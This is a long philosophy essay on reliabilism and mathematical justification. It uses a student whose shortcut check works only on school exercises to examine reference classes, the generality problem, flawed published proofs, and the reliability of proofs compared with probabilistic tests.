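His example extends one of Goldman's. A man with good eyesight looks at a barn and believes that it is a barn. It happens to be the only real one in Barn Facade County, where the other 999 apparent barns are facades that he could not tell from real barns. The other 99 counties in the state have only real barns. The rest of the country is as full of facades as Barn Facade County, but in the world as a whole real barns outnumber facades.

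Suppose there are fifty states of a hundred counties, each county has 1,000 apparent barns, and a county full of facades has only one real barn. In the man's county, 0.1 per cent of the apparent barns are real. In his state, the figure is 99,001 out of 100,000, or about 99 per cent. In the country, it is 103,901 out of 5,000,000, or about 2 per cent, and in the world it is high again. The man's eyesight is the same throughout. Brandom accepts that reliability can sometimes turn a true belief into knowledge, but he thinks the choice of reference class depends on the interests of whoever is assessing the belief.

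One answer is to count every facade, however distant, but weight each by the chance that the man would end up in front of it. Nearby facades then matter a great deal and those in other states hardly at all, so he counts as unreliable without anyone having to draw a boundary. This answer is sensible and does not depend on knowing the verdict beforehand. For Ben, however, it gives the result the critic wants, because the claims he is likely to face are school exercises, and he is always right about those.

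### Typical situations and wide ranges

Alston starts from the idea that reliability is a disposition, like elasticity. A thermometer that has just come off the assembly line can be reliable before anyone has used it. The same must hold for Ben's check. Its reliability depends on how he would do over a suitable range of cases, so the truth of all his actual beliefs is not enough to establish it.

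On this view, a suitable range must contain enough cases, and they must vary in ways that rule out other explanations of the results. A test of arithmetical ability, for example, should not consist only of very easy problems. Alston adds that the cases should be the sort people typically encounter. So, for him, a thermometer can be reliable even though it would not work on the sun, and someone can reliably recognise beech trees even though they would fail if a scientist were stimulating their brain. He admits that "typical" is vague and that what counts as typical can change with culture and technology, but he thinks the concept of reliability is loose in the same way.

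These conditions count against Ben. Every exercise at his school has a low degree, which is why his check works there, so his success is weak evidence that the check is reliable more widely. If "typical" refers to what people in general encounter when they think about whole numbers, the range will include claims about primes and inequalities. Alston gives no separate rule for people with unusually sheltered lives. But if everybody had the same curriculum as Ben, low-degree identities would be the typical case. Only the variety condition would then count against him, and people who had never met any other kind of claim might not know to vary the degree.

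David Henderson and Terence Horgan argue for a much wider range, using an example similar to Ben's. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and it was yellow. She now takes every yellow building for a barn. By chance, she lives in a region where all the yellow buildings are barns and most of the other apparent barns are facades. Her method is locally reliable, because it produces mostly true beliefs in her surroundings, but it is not globally reliable, because it would not do so across a wide variety of surroundings. Athena lives in the same region but has long experience with barns. She judges by their general look, so she often mistakes the facades for barns. Henderson and Horgan nevertheless hold that Athena's beliefs are justified and Fortuna's are not. They argue that people want justified beliefs to come from a method refined by experience, and that such a method will be reliable across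 a wide range of possible worlds.

If they are right, a reliabilist has a reason unrelated to mathematics to prefer a wide range, and Ben is in the same position as Fortuna. But a wide range also excludes some methods that seem good. Peter Graham points out that some birds recognise their mates by beak colour alone. This works in the wild but would fail in many other possible environments, just as human eyesight would fail in a world of convincing replicas. Graham thinks the trouble with Fortuna is that her method is reliable only by luck. Ben's luck is harder to describe, since the formula for cubes could not have been false, but one can say he is lucky in the exercises he is given.

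### Adler's inspector

All of these proposals assume that once the range is fixed, a better score means a better justified belief. *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (Adler 2005) challenges that assumption with an example. A factory knows that exactly one in every 1,000 of its widgets is defective, and it gives two inspectors, Smith and Jones, a device for detecting the defect. Smith ignores his device and plays a video game, looking up only to stamp each widget "OK". He is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests every widget carefully, but the device is hard to use, so she has a 0.003 chance of error each time.

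Smith tells his manager that his method is faster and more accurate than Jones's, and offers to bet on any widget about which they disagree. Adler thinks this should not persuade the manager. Jones can know that the widget in front of her is good, whereas Smith can know only that it very probably is, just as someone with one lottery ticket can know only that she will very probably lose. Smith's method guarantees that he will be wrong about one widget in each batch. Jones may get a whole batch right, and when she errs, it is because something has interfered with a good method. If a particular widget were defective, Smith would still pass it, but Jones would not.

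Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, replies that the case is less awkward than it looks, because the figure of 0.003 covers two kinds of mistake. The most natural reading is that Jones has this chance of passing a defective widget and the same chance of rejecting a good one. In a million widgets, her results would on average be:

| | Jones says "OK" | Jones says "defective" |
|---|---|---|
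| Good widgets | 996,003 | 2,997 |
| Defective widgets | 3 | 997 |

Jones makes 3,000 mistakes over all her verdicts, while Smith makes 1,000. But Jones is wrong only three of the 996,006 times she says "OK", so her "OK" verdicts are 99.9997 per cent reliable, compared with 99.9 per cent for Smith's. When she says "defective", she is right only about a quarter of the time. Comesaña concludes that a reliabilist can say, as most people would, that Jones is better justified than Smith in believing that a widget is good.

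Adler had calculated the same 0.999997 for an inspector who combines the detector's reading with the known rate of defects, but he treated this as a further method that Jones does not use. Whether Jones does the calculation should make no difference to a reliabilist, because her justification depends on how likely her belief is to be true. The figure of 0.997 could instead mean the chance that a widget is good when Jones says "OK". But as Comesaña shows, the detector would then have to be very inaccurate. It might recognise only 35 per cent of good widgets while passing 99.9 per cent of defective ones, and few people would still think Jones better justified.

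The reply shows that whether Jones is more reliable than Smith depends on whether one counts all her verdicts or only those with the same content as the belief in question, a choice that is easy to overlook.

Comesaña also offers a measure on which Smith is not justified at all. It is the chance of having the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the chance of having it if the belief is false. Smith's evidence is only that the widget comes from a batch with one defect in 1,000. He would have that evidence whether or not the widget is defective, so his ratio is 1. Jones's is 0.997 divided by 0.003, or about 332. Ben's check discriminates even better than Jones's detector, because within his school range every true identity passes and, slips aside, no false one does. His check depends on the particular identity he is testing, so his problem is different from Smith's.

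A reliabilist who defines reliability by probability still has to choose a range when the claims are mathematical. Comesaña prefers probabilities to counts of true beliefs, partly because counting requires a decision about which merely possible cases are close enough to matter. He takes the relevant process to be believing a particular claim on particular evidence, and on one of his definitions it is reliable if the evidence makes the claim sufficiently probable. This works for widgets, but on the standard theory of probability a mathematical truth has probability one whatever the evidence. Ben's twenty cases, Ada's proof and a wild guess would all count as perfectly reliable grounds for the formula for cubes, and Goldman's confused Nelson would be justified again. To avoid this, a reliabilist has to consider how often other claims believed on the same kind of evidence are true, and so has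 to choose a range of claims.

Adler suggests that Smith lacks understanding, and that a reliabilist cannot account for this by arguing that people who understand less will make more mistakes in the long run. Whether they do depends on what they happen to encounter. He mentions psychological studies that found people's intuitive physics to be largely Aristotelian. It seldom causes errors at the speeds and in the weak gravity of ordinary life, so people's judgements are mostly true even though they misunderstand why things move as they do. Ben's grasp of polynomials is similar, in that his school gives him no occasion to find out that he is wrong.

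### Beliefs taken from an image classifier

In 2023 the philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued that reliabilists should measure reliability over a small range, and not only in mathematics. His main example is someone who cannot see a picture and believes the label it gets from an image classifier, a program that identifies what pictures contain. The best classifiers of the kind he discusses, which date from about 2018 to 2021, correctly labelled over 90 per cent of the test pictures their developers had held back from training. But most possible inputs are meaningless patterns of pixels, and a classifier would usually label those too. Classifiers could also mislabel realistic pictures. When Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles in 2019, the classifier they tested got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough, for example.

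Buijsman argues that people can still gain justified beliefs from such a program when they use it on ordinary pictures. Since the program is unreliable over all possible inputs, its reliability must be measured over a smaller range. One system that works well within a limited range and badly outside it is enough for the argument, so it does not matter whether later classifiers still make these mistakes. Buijsman does not think that describing the user's method more narrowly would give the same result, because the user does exactly the same thing whatever the picture.

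Buijsman's proposal limits the range in two ways. First, the cases must resemble the actual one in content. If the belief is that a picture contains a hammer, the relevant cases are the pictures in which the program reports a hammer and those in which it should have. Second, the inputs must be similar to the actual input and differ from it only in plausible ways. A face may vary in shape, for example, but not gain a third eye. A program that judged people's gender from photographs was about 99 per cent accurate for white men and 65.3 per cent accurate for the group it judged least accurately. On this proposal, a user could be justified in believing its verdict on a white man's face but not on a face from that group. Buijsman adds that the reliability must not be accidental and suggests that training can make it non-accidental, though he leaves a full account of this for later work.

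The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the user's belief is justified. Many people would agree, but perhaps because they imagine she knows the program has done well in tests. This would give her a reason to trust it on ordinary pictures, much as Cleo has a reason to trust twenty cases. Buijsman considers users who may have heard that the program is accurate but have little other information. If they haven't even heard that, it is less obvious that they are justified.

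Buijsman insists that nobody should choose the range by looking at where the method succeeds. In an example from Jack Lyons, someone multiplies two numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but for no other pair of positive whole numbers. Lyons thinks the person's belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is no better justified than their other answers, and uses the case to argue against local ranges. Buijsman replies that a range of reasonable size would include problems such as 2 × 3 and 3 × 3, so the method would still be unreliable.

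Ben is harder to exclude on this proposal. The claims most like the formula for cubes are presumably the formulas for squares and fourth powers, and other identities with slightly different coefficients. His check works for infinitely many of these. Counting every claim of the form "for all n" as similar would include the claim about primes, but then it is unclear why an upside-down bus should not count as similar to an upright one. Requiring that reliability be non-accidental may not help either. Suppose Ben tried various shortcuts at school and kept this one because his teacher always marked the results correct. The check's local success would then result from a kind of training, as the classifier's does.

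### The period over which reliability is measured

A range also needs limits in time. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that reliabilists have hardly ever said which of a method's past and future results count. Storm forecasting, for instance, is more accurate than it once was and may become less accurate if the climate grows more erratic. Frise sets out five possible accounts, and Ben's case shows how they differ. Suppose he is the only person who ever uses his check. He forms 300 beliefs with it at school, all true, and 700 later at university, of which 150 are true. In total, 450 of the 1,000 are true. For simplicity, Frise assumes that reliability requires slightly more than half of the beliefs to be true.

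| Account | Results that count | Reliable while Ben is at school? | Reliable at the end of university? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The running total, which must be good enough at every time | No | No |
| Opportune | Everything up to one special date | Yes if the date is his last day at school, no if it is the end of university | The same answer as before |
| Period | Everything between two fixed dates | Yes if these are his school years, no if they are his university years | The same answer as before |
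| Historical | Everything so far | Yes | No |
| Proximate | Everything around the present time | Yes | No |

On the enduring account, Ben's belief in the formula for cubes was unjustified at school because of mistakes he had not yet made. On the historical account, the belief was justified at school but may stop being justified years later, although he has not thought about it since. One could avoid this change by saying that a belief keeps the status it had when he formed it, but then two identical beliefs, formed in the same way on different days, could differ in status.

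Frise raises three general problems for accounts of this kind. First, they would let people discover facts about the world too easily. Suppose that most of humanity will one day live in machines that feed them false experiences, so that over the whole of history perception produces more false beliefs than true ones. If future results count, perception is then unreliable. But everyone is confident that perception justifies beliefs, so anybody with good reason to accept reliabilism could work out by reflection alone that this future will not happen. Second, when a method is close to the threshold for reliability, the truth of a single belief can decide whether everything the method produces is justified, including that belief. Third, a method's reliability could fluctuate around the threshold. Maria, watching a sunset, would then be justified at one moment in believing that the sun is setting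 and unjustified at the next, because of other people's results that she knows nothing about.

This problem differs from that of how broadly to describe a method. Someone who knew that the right description was "seeing in bad light" would still have to decide whether next year's cases of seeing in bad light count. Treating reliability as a disposition, as Alston does, makes the actual record less important. But Frise argues that defenders of such views still include the actual world among the possible worlds over which they measure reliability, so they still have to decide which past and future cases count. The choice of period makes no difference for valid deduction, which preserves truth at all times.

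### Whether a reliabilist can choose a range fairly

Alston accepts something close to the critic's third premise. He warns that if philosophers classify the process behind a belief to fit a verdict they have already reached, people will suspect that reliability is not the basic source of justification. He is right, but this is an objection only to making the choice in order to fit the verdict. A manufacturer can specify the temperatures at which a thermometer is meant to work before anyone tests it. A reliabilist can likewise settle on a range by thinking about eyesight and memory, and only then apply it to Ben. If Ben is unreliable over that range, the reliabilist has explained the verdict without assuming it.

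Her real difficulty is that several ranges have independent support but give different verdicts on Ben. He is as reliable as Ada if she weights cases by how likely he is to meet them, or counts those most similar to the formula for cubes, but less reliable if she requires variety or uses situations typical of people in general. Choosing between these ways of selecting a range by their results for Ben would be no better than choosing the range itself by its result. She needs a reason why one of them is right for a belief that someone takes himself to have proved.

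A fairly natural range would include all claims about whole numbers, whether or not anyone ever mentions them to Ben, since he would apply his check to any of them. There is no definite proportion over so many claims, so the reliabilist would have to require that a method of proof never lead from truth to falsehood, which makes weights unnecessary. This is a much stricter standard than she applies to eyesight, but it is what people ordinarily expect of a proof. Ada's rules meet it, but Ben's check does not.

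The critic's argument therefore fails against a reliabilist who accepts this standard for proof and ignores slips. But Schechter's aliens, with their one-step proof of Fermat's last theorem, also meet the standard, as does Boghossian's reasoner. Even the widest range gives a reliabilist no reason to rank Ada above them.

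## How reliable human reasoning and published proofs are

The calculation of Ada's score assumed that she makes only random slips, at an invented rate, but some mistakes are not random. Psychologists have found simple inferences that nearly everyone gets wrong in the same way, and mathematicians have sometimes accepted a faulty proof for years. Such mistakes may come from a way of reasoning that works only within limits, as Ben's does, rather than from slips in a good one.

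### Inferences that seem obvious but are invalid

Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999), in *Illusory inferences*, gave people problems about hands of cards. One of them, slightly reworded, is this:

> If the hand contains a king, it contains an ace, or else if it doesn't contain a king, it contains an ace. It does contain a king. What follows?

Most people answer that the hand contains an ace. But "or else" normally means that exactly one of the two statements is true. If there were an ace, both would be true, at least on the standard logical reading of "if". So there is no ace. Even if someone understands "if" differently, or takes "or else" to allow both statements to be true, the usual answer doesn't follow, because the hand might have a king and no ace, which would make the first statement false.

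The participants were 16 Princeton students with no training in logic. Each worked on two problems of this kind and two similar control problems, which Johnson-Laird and Savary expected people to get right. The students saw the problems in random order, took as long as they liked, and wrote down their own conclusions. All 16 gave the predicted wrong answer to both illusory problems. For the controls, 88 per cent answered one correctly and 100 per cent answered the other correctly. The students' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.4 for the wrong answers and 4.3 for the controls.

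Carelessness alone does not explain these mistakes. A colleague, Bonnie Meyer, repeated the experiment on a small scale, asking people to think aloud and warning some of them that the problems could be tricky. Those she warned worked more slowly but made the same mistakes. One suspected that something was wrong but could not work out what. People might also have misread the problem as saying that there is an ace whether or not there is a king, so in their next experiment Johnson-Laird and Savary stated outright that one statement was true and the other false. They report that their three experiments confirmed the illusions and ruled out several such explanations.

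Their own explanation is that people reason by imagining the possibilities that the premises allow. To save memory, people represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. Here people imagine one hand with a king and an ace, and another with an ace and no king. Learning that there is a king leaves only the first hand, so they conclude that there is an ace. They overlook that if one of the statements is true, the other must be false.

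Johnson-Laird discovered the effect by accident, when his program for simulating this kind of reasoning reached a conclusion that its more complete analysis rejected. The rejection seemed so obviously wrong that he looked for a bug, until he worked through the problem by hand and saw that the rejection was correct. He and Savary then used the program to search a very large set of inferences, and found relatively few on which the shortcut fails.

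These illusions also occur with words other than "if". In an earlier study of reasoning about probability, Johnson-Laird and Savary (1996) found that 88 per cent of participants chose an impossible outcome as the more probable one in at least one problem. The review *Illusions in Reasoning* covers further cases with words such as "permitted" and "causes".

If this explanation is right, the shortcut is much like Ben's check. It usually gives the right answer, but it fails on a particular kind of problem and is just as compelling when it fails. The shortcut also complicates Alston's suggestion that a person who seems to be using modus ponens may really be following a worse rule that happens to agree with it. Untrained people may often do something like this. If so, their method would be imperfect even if we ignored their slips, because these errors are part of the method.

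The experiments show that people make systematic errors as well as slips, but they do not show that people are as unreliable as Ben. The students gave 30 correct answers out of 64 (47 per cent) across all four problems, and 30 out of 32 on the controls alone. Neither figure measures how often people's everyday inferences are correct, because the experimenters chose half of the problems expecting people to fail them. People can also learn to avoid such errors. In *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning*, Yang and Johnson-Laird report what they call the first effective antidote, for illusions that involve words such as "all" and "some". The illusions give no reason to think that any step in Ada's proof is invalid.

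### Mistakes in published proofs

Mathematicians have more training than these students and can reread a written proof line by line, but they too disagree about which arguments are valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised. This suggests the mathematicians disagreed about how much a proof may take for granted, so the study is weak evidence about how often they accept false theorems.

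Some published proofs have contained clearer mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found that it failed in one of its many subcases. De Toffoli (2020) gives another example in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*. Max Dehn published an argument for a result in topology in 1910, and others used the result to prove further theorems. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the argument in 1929, and nobody proved the result until 1957.

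Kempe's and Dehn's conclusions were both true, so they would count as successes in a tally of true beliefs. A mathematical community may therefore be more reliable about which theorems are true than about which proofs are correct.

Hamami, in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, argues that such cases are rare. Major journals seldom retract papers, although some corrections may in effect be retractions. Mathematicians have also translated a significant part of the literature into a form that a computer can check, and in the vast majority of cases the original proof survived. One example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Twelve referees spent years on it and were only 99 per cent sure it was correct, but a complete computer-checked version appeared in 2017. This is good evidence about important theorems,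 but weaker evidence about ordinary papers, which fewer people read and hardly anyone translates.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

From about 1860 to 1961, a group of Italian mathematicians studied curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo, one of the group's leaders, described how they constructed many surfaces in their minds and sorted them into two imaginary display cases (quoted in De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022, *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*). One case held the "regular" surfaces, to which they could extend the main properties of plane curves by analogy, and the other held the "irregular" surfaces, where the analogy had exceptions of all kinds.

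Castelnuovo's colleagues, unlike Ben, noticed where their analogy stopped working. They looked for properties that surfaces of both kinds might share, tested these on new examples, and only then looked for a proof. But Federigo Enriques, another leader of the school, sometimes felt no need for one. On a walk, his student Fabio Conforto once told him that he could not see the truth of a statement they had both tried and failed to prove. Enriques pointed his stick at a dog on a window sill and replied that Conforto might as well say he couldn't see the dog. When Conforto published this story in 1947, he thought the statement perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

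The school's most persistent difficulty was with irregular surfaces. There are two ways to define a number called the genus of a surface, and a surface is irregular if they give different results. If the difference is q, then according to the Fundamental Theorem of Algebraic Surfaces a certain space associated with the surface has exactly q dimensions. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, trace the attempts to prove it:

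| Year | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Enriques | Relies on an assumption not proved in every case |
| 1905 | Francesco Severi | Relies on the same assumption |
| 1910 | Henri Poincaré | Correct, but uses methods from outside algebra |
| 1938 | Beniamino Segre | Fails and cannot be repaired |
| 1942 | Enriques | Has the right ideas, but a significant gap |
| 1942 | Severi | Contains a radical error |
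| 1960s | David Mumford | Correct and algebraic |

Mathematicians accepted the first two proofs for about fifteen years, until Severi himself pointed out the unproved assumption in 1921. The Italians knew of Poincaré's proof but wanted one that used only algebraic geometry. Mumford's proof depended on a theory that Alexander Grothendieck had developed long after the Italian school's best years.

De Toffoli and Fontanari conclude that what the Italian school of algebraic geometry accepted as proof gradually became less rigorous. A rigorous proof, in their sense, is one that would convince a suitably trained mathematician that a fully formal version exists. Some of the results the school accepted were false. Severi, who had great authority in Italian mathematics, increasingly presented conjectures as if he had proved them. Enriques was more open about the weak points in his work, and Mumford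 wrote in 2011 that his intuitions never seemed to fail him. If so, Enriques was very reliable about which statements were true, even though he could not always give his colleagues an argument they could check.

Historians chose to study this school partly because it went wrong, so we cannot infer from it how often mathematicians err. It shows that several experts can rely on the same unproved assumption, and that a second expert may therefore overlook the same problem as the first.

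### Proofs compared with probabilistic tests

Some mathematicians and philosophers have argued that proof is not always the best route to mathematical truth because humans are fallible. Hamami calls this the reliability argument. Anyone who checks a proof may overlook a mistake, so checking a proof may be no more reliable than a good test that is not a proof.

The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers is a standard example. Certain numbers smaller than n, called witnesses, reveal through a calculation that n is not prime. A prime has no witnesses, but if n is greater than 4 and not prime, more than three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses. The test picks k smaller numbers at random and declares n prime if none of them is a witness. It never rejects a prime, and if n is not prime:

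chance of wrongly declaring n prime < (1/4)ᵏ

With ten random numbers, the chance is less than one in a million, and with fifty it is less than one in 10³⁰. Perhaps only 50 or 100 people could fully follow Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey argued that if there is even a one per cent chance that all of them have missed the same subtle error, many computed results are more secure than the theorem.

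The Miller–Rabin test is more like Cleo's use of twenty cases than Ben's, because a theorem about witnesses explains why a few trials are informative. Hamami points out that the test would become a proof if it tried every number smaller than n. In fact, trying a quarter of them and finding no witness would be enough, because a composite number has too few non-witnesses to allow that result.

Hamami accepts the reliability argument. Mathematicians can make a proof more reliable by checking it again and a probabilistic test more reliable by running it longer, and there is no theoretical upper limit on the reliability of either. Which is more reliable therefore depends on how much effort has gone into each. But Hamami argues that proof has a different advantage. If a proof contains only repairable mistakes, competent mathematicians will find and correct them after a finite number of attempts,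 and the corrected proof guarantees that the theorem is true. More runs of a probabilistic test reduce the uncertainty but never remove it, unless the test turns into a proof.

This argument assumes that mathematicians are fallible but do not miss the same mistake every time. Hamami says anyone who did would be defective, not just fallible. The card problems weaken this assumption, since all 16 students made the same errors, and the people Meyer warned kept making them. Shared errors also make repeated checking less useful. If five readers each have an independent one in ten chance of missing a mistake, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If they would all miss it for the same reason, that chance could be as high as one in ten.

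The historical cases partly support Hamami, since Heawood, Kneser and Severi did eventually find the mistakes. But every known case is one in which somebody found the mistake, and nobody can count the mistakes that remain hidden. Hamami grants that mathematicians can never be certain they have corrected the last mistake, but thinks it is enough to have evidence that they usually correct mistakes in an acceptable time.

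Ben's check does not improve in this way. He could redo his arithmetic for ever without finding the fault, which lies in the step from twenty cases to all cases. Trying more cases would not give him a guarantee either, unless he also learned something like the fact about roots. He therefore differs from Ada even at his school, where he never reaches a false conclusion. But Hamami presents this as a difference in something other than reliability, so a reliabilist who used it would be adding to reliabilism. The difference also explains why mathematicians insist on proof, not why a belief is justified. Hamami allows that someone can be justified in believing that a number is prime because it passed the Miller–Rabin test.

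### Justification without a correct proof

Mathematicians may take years to reach a correct proof, and De Toffoli (2025) argues in *Mathematical Justification without Proof* that a faulty one can sometimes justify a belief in the meantime. She compares Kempe, whose proof of the four-colour theorem was faulty, with two imaginary mathematicians. Mr. Absent is careless and believes the theorem because of an argument full of glaring mistakes. Ms. Acid is brilliant and meticulous, but she accepts the same argument because a rival has secretly drugged her. None of the three has a correct proof, but De Toffoli holds that only Kempe was justified.

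In her account, a simil-proof is an argument that meets a mathematical community's standards for proofs at a given time. A mathematician's belief is justified if it is based on a simil-proof and she has no evidence that the conclusion is false or the argument defective. The community must also function well, meaning that most arguments that meet its standards have true conclusions and no mistakes that ruin the proof. Kempe met these conditions until Heawood found the error in his proof.

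De Toffoli's main rival here is Huemer, who holds that a fallacious argument can justify a person's belief if it seems sound to her and she has no grounds for doubting it. De Toffoli thinks this makes justification too easy to get, since Ms. Acid and Ben would both have it.

One could also object that Kempe had a good excuse for his belief but was not justified in it. De Toffoli replies that he did more than avoid blame, because his work was exemplary and other experts had approved it. She adds that Euclid's proofs also fall short of modern standards, since they sometimes rely on diagrams where an axiom is missing. If only a fully correct proof could justify belief in a theorem, hardly anyone before the late nineteenth century would have been justified in believing one. This is a strong reason to accept that a proof can justify belief despite gaps that someone could later fill, but it is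 less persuasive for Kempe, because his argument failed at a step he needed.

Kempe's case is awkward for a reliabilist who requires that a method of proof never lead from truth to falsehood. One of his steps did not follow, so by this standard he was no more justified than Ben. She could accept this and say that Kempe was excused but not justified. Or she could describe his method more broadly, as careful reasoning that other experts then check, which is very reliable but not perfect. But that would mean giving up the strict standard, and she would need another reason to deny that Ben is justified.

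De Toffoli's account also requires reliability, but of the community instead of the individual, so it faces a similar problem about range. If everyone at Ben's school accepts checking twenty cases as a proof, all the conclusions they reach there are still true. Their arguments don't obviously contain ruinous mistakes either, since adding the fact about roots would repair every one, much as a later axiom repaired some of Euclid's. De Toffoli's account is mainly about professional mathematicians, but she suggests that it might extend to isolated or defective communities by linking them to the closest well-functioning one. Ben's argument would then have to meet the standards of ordinary mathematicians, which it does not.

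In her earlier paper, De Toffoli argues that reliability is not enough for the kind of justification mathematicians expect of one another. She imagines Gianna, a mathematician whose beliefs come from an extremely reliable mechanism that nobody can examine. Gianna may be right more often than anyone else, but she cannot offer arguments for her beliefs, so nobody can detect or correct her errors. De Toffoli allows that Gianna's beliefs may be justified in some other way. Ben at least has an argument he can show others, and a classmate who tried the identity of degree 20 at n = 20 could show him what is wrong with his argument.

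## Replies open to reliabilists

A reliabilist can exclude Ben by requiring that a method of proof never lead from truth to falsehood. But this standard also excludes Kempe, and the mathoids meet it, since everything they find obvious is true. Reliabilists have devised other responses to difficult cases, mostly with perception in mind. Ben is the hard test for those responses while he is still at school, because his check never fails there.

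### Describing the method more finely

Only types of process have success rates, and the process that forms any given belief belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. She is using her eyesight, which is fairly reliable. She is also classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly, though here the obstruction is glass. The generality problem is to find a rule that picks out the type whose reliability matters.

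Conee and Feldman want the rule to be general, because choosing a type case by case would explain no more than saying that the "suitable" horse wins each race. They also want it to give plausible verdicts without bringing in judgements about justification under another name. A theory with only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, might give good verdicts but would be reliabilist only in name. For the same reason, a reliabilist cannot simply classify Ada's method as good proof and Ben's as bad proof.

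Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson look for the rule in ordinary language. People who see a picture of a Labrador usually call it a dog, not a Labrador or an animal, and they may agree similarly on how to describe the way someone forms a belief. Beddor reports an experiment in which Jönsson showed people clips from *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For twelve of the sixteen prompts, more than half the participants chose the same verb. In a second experiment, some participants rated how reliable the characters' processes were and others rated how justified the characters' beliefs were, and the two sets of ratings correlated strongly.

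Many people would probably say that Ada proved the formula for cubes and that Ben generalised from examples, which often leads to error. This gives the verdict the reliabilist wants. But anyone who doesn't know about roots would describe Cleo the same way as Ben, since she does the same calculations. And people might say that the mathoids "just see" that Fermat's last theorem is true, just as they would say that they themselves "just see" that 0 + 1 = 1.

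Comesaña proposes that the relevant type is believing a particular claim on particular evidence. This puts Cleo and Ben in different types, because Cleo's evidence includes what she knows about roots. But both types are perfectly reliable, since the formula for cubes is a necessary truth. Conee and Feldman make this objection to all types so narrow that they can produce only one belief.

They add an example in which two people respond to the same feature of an elm leaf, the tiny notches around its edge. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six (his "tree number"), and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. If only elms have exactly that look, a process type that goes from that look to the belief "this is an elm" is perfectly reliable for both. Ben and Cleo are similar, since both start from twenty matching results, which could not occur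 for an identity of low degree unless it were true.

One way to avoid such narrow types, which Beddor credits to Becker, is to use the narrowest process that is causally at work and can be described without mentioning what the belief is about. Another is to give the evidence a larger role, but then reliabilists have to say how to describe the evidence. Beddor imagines a person who sees a leaf with five lobes and believes it is a maple leaf, but who doesn't know that maples have five lobes and would have believed the same of a leaf with four. Her exact experience is a reliable sign of a maple, but her belief doesn't depend on the number of lobes, which is what makes the experience a reliable sign.

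James Beebe proposes a statistical way to pick the relevant type. He begins with all episodes in which thinkers with the same basic mental capacities solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure. He then divides this class by any factor that changes the probability of a true belief, such as good light or a short distance, until no other factor makes a difference. The relevant type is the broadest class that needs no further division. Whether it is Wednesday should not matter, because it doesn't affect how well people see.

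Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that if this rule selects a type at all, it makes every true belief reliable. Suppose a class contains 450 true beliefs and 550 false ones. Being one of the 450 is itself a factor that raises the probability of truth from 0.45 to 1, so the rule requires dividing the class. The same applies to any class that mixes true and false beliefs. Every true belief therefore ends up in a perfectly reliable class and every false one in a perfectly unreliable class, so a lucky guess counts as justified.

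Dutant and Olsson argue that it isn't enough for reliabilists to forbid factors that one can identify only by looking at whether the belief is true. Suppose Smith calls every tree with fairly big leaves a maple. She is much more likely to be right when there are maples nearby. One can identify this factor without looking at whether her belief is true, so the rule still moves her into a more reliable class, although her method is as bad as before.

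Ben does even better under the repaired rule. Someone can tell from a claim's form whether it is a polynomial identity of low degree, without knowing whether it is true, and all such identities that Ben accepts are true. The rule would therefore require dividing any class that contained both his belief about cubes and some of his mistakes about primes, and his belief about cubes would end up in a class where his beliefs are all true. Ben would then count as equal to Ada in reliability, even after he had left school and begun to make mistakes.

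Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science, which already distinguishes between processes for its own purposes, such as navigating by landmarks and navigating by tracking one's own movements. Lyons identifies a process by the procedure the mind carries out and the psychological variables that affect how well it works, such as how the person distributes attention. On this proposal, Ben uses the same process for every claim, whatever the polynomial's degree, because the degree makes no difference to what goes on in his mind. Cleo uses a different process, because she would stop if the degree were too high.

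This is the best of these answers for a reliabilist because it gives her a reason to reject "checking identities of low degree" as a description of Ben's method that has nothing to do with Ben. Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, separates the question of which process has to be reliable from the question of where it has to be reliable. But Lyons answers only the first, and the process he would attribute to Ben never fails at Ben's school.

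### Normal conditions and the evil demon

Many reliabilists now think that a process need not be reliable in the believer's own surroundings to justify beliefs. They think this because of an objection that Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised in the early 1980s, now known as the new evil demon problem. In Beddor's version, a demon gives Renée the experiences of an ordinary life, but none of the things she seems to see are there. Her perception is thoroughly unreliable, yet most epistemologists who discuss the case think she is as justified in her beliefs as someone with the same experiences in an ordinary world.

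In 1986, Goldman responded by measuring reliability in normal worlds, meaning possible worlds that fit people's general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so Renée's beliefs are justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* lists two objections. First, if clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds, it could not justify anyone's beliefs even in a world where it worked as well as sight. Second, the proposal makes it trivial that the general beliefs that define normality are justified, when whether they are justified seems to be a serious question. Beddor adds that these general beliefs may contradict one another, in which case no world would be normal.

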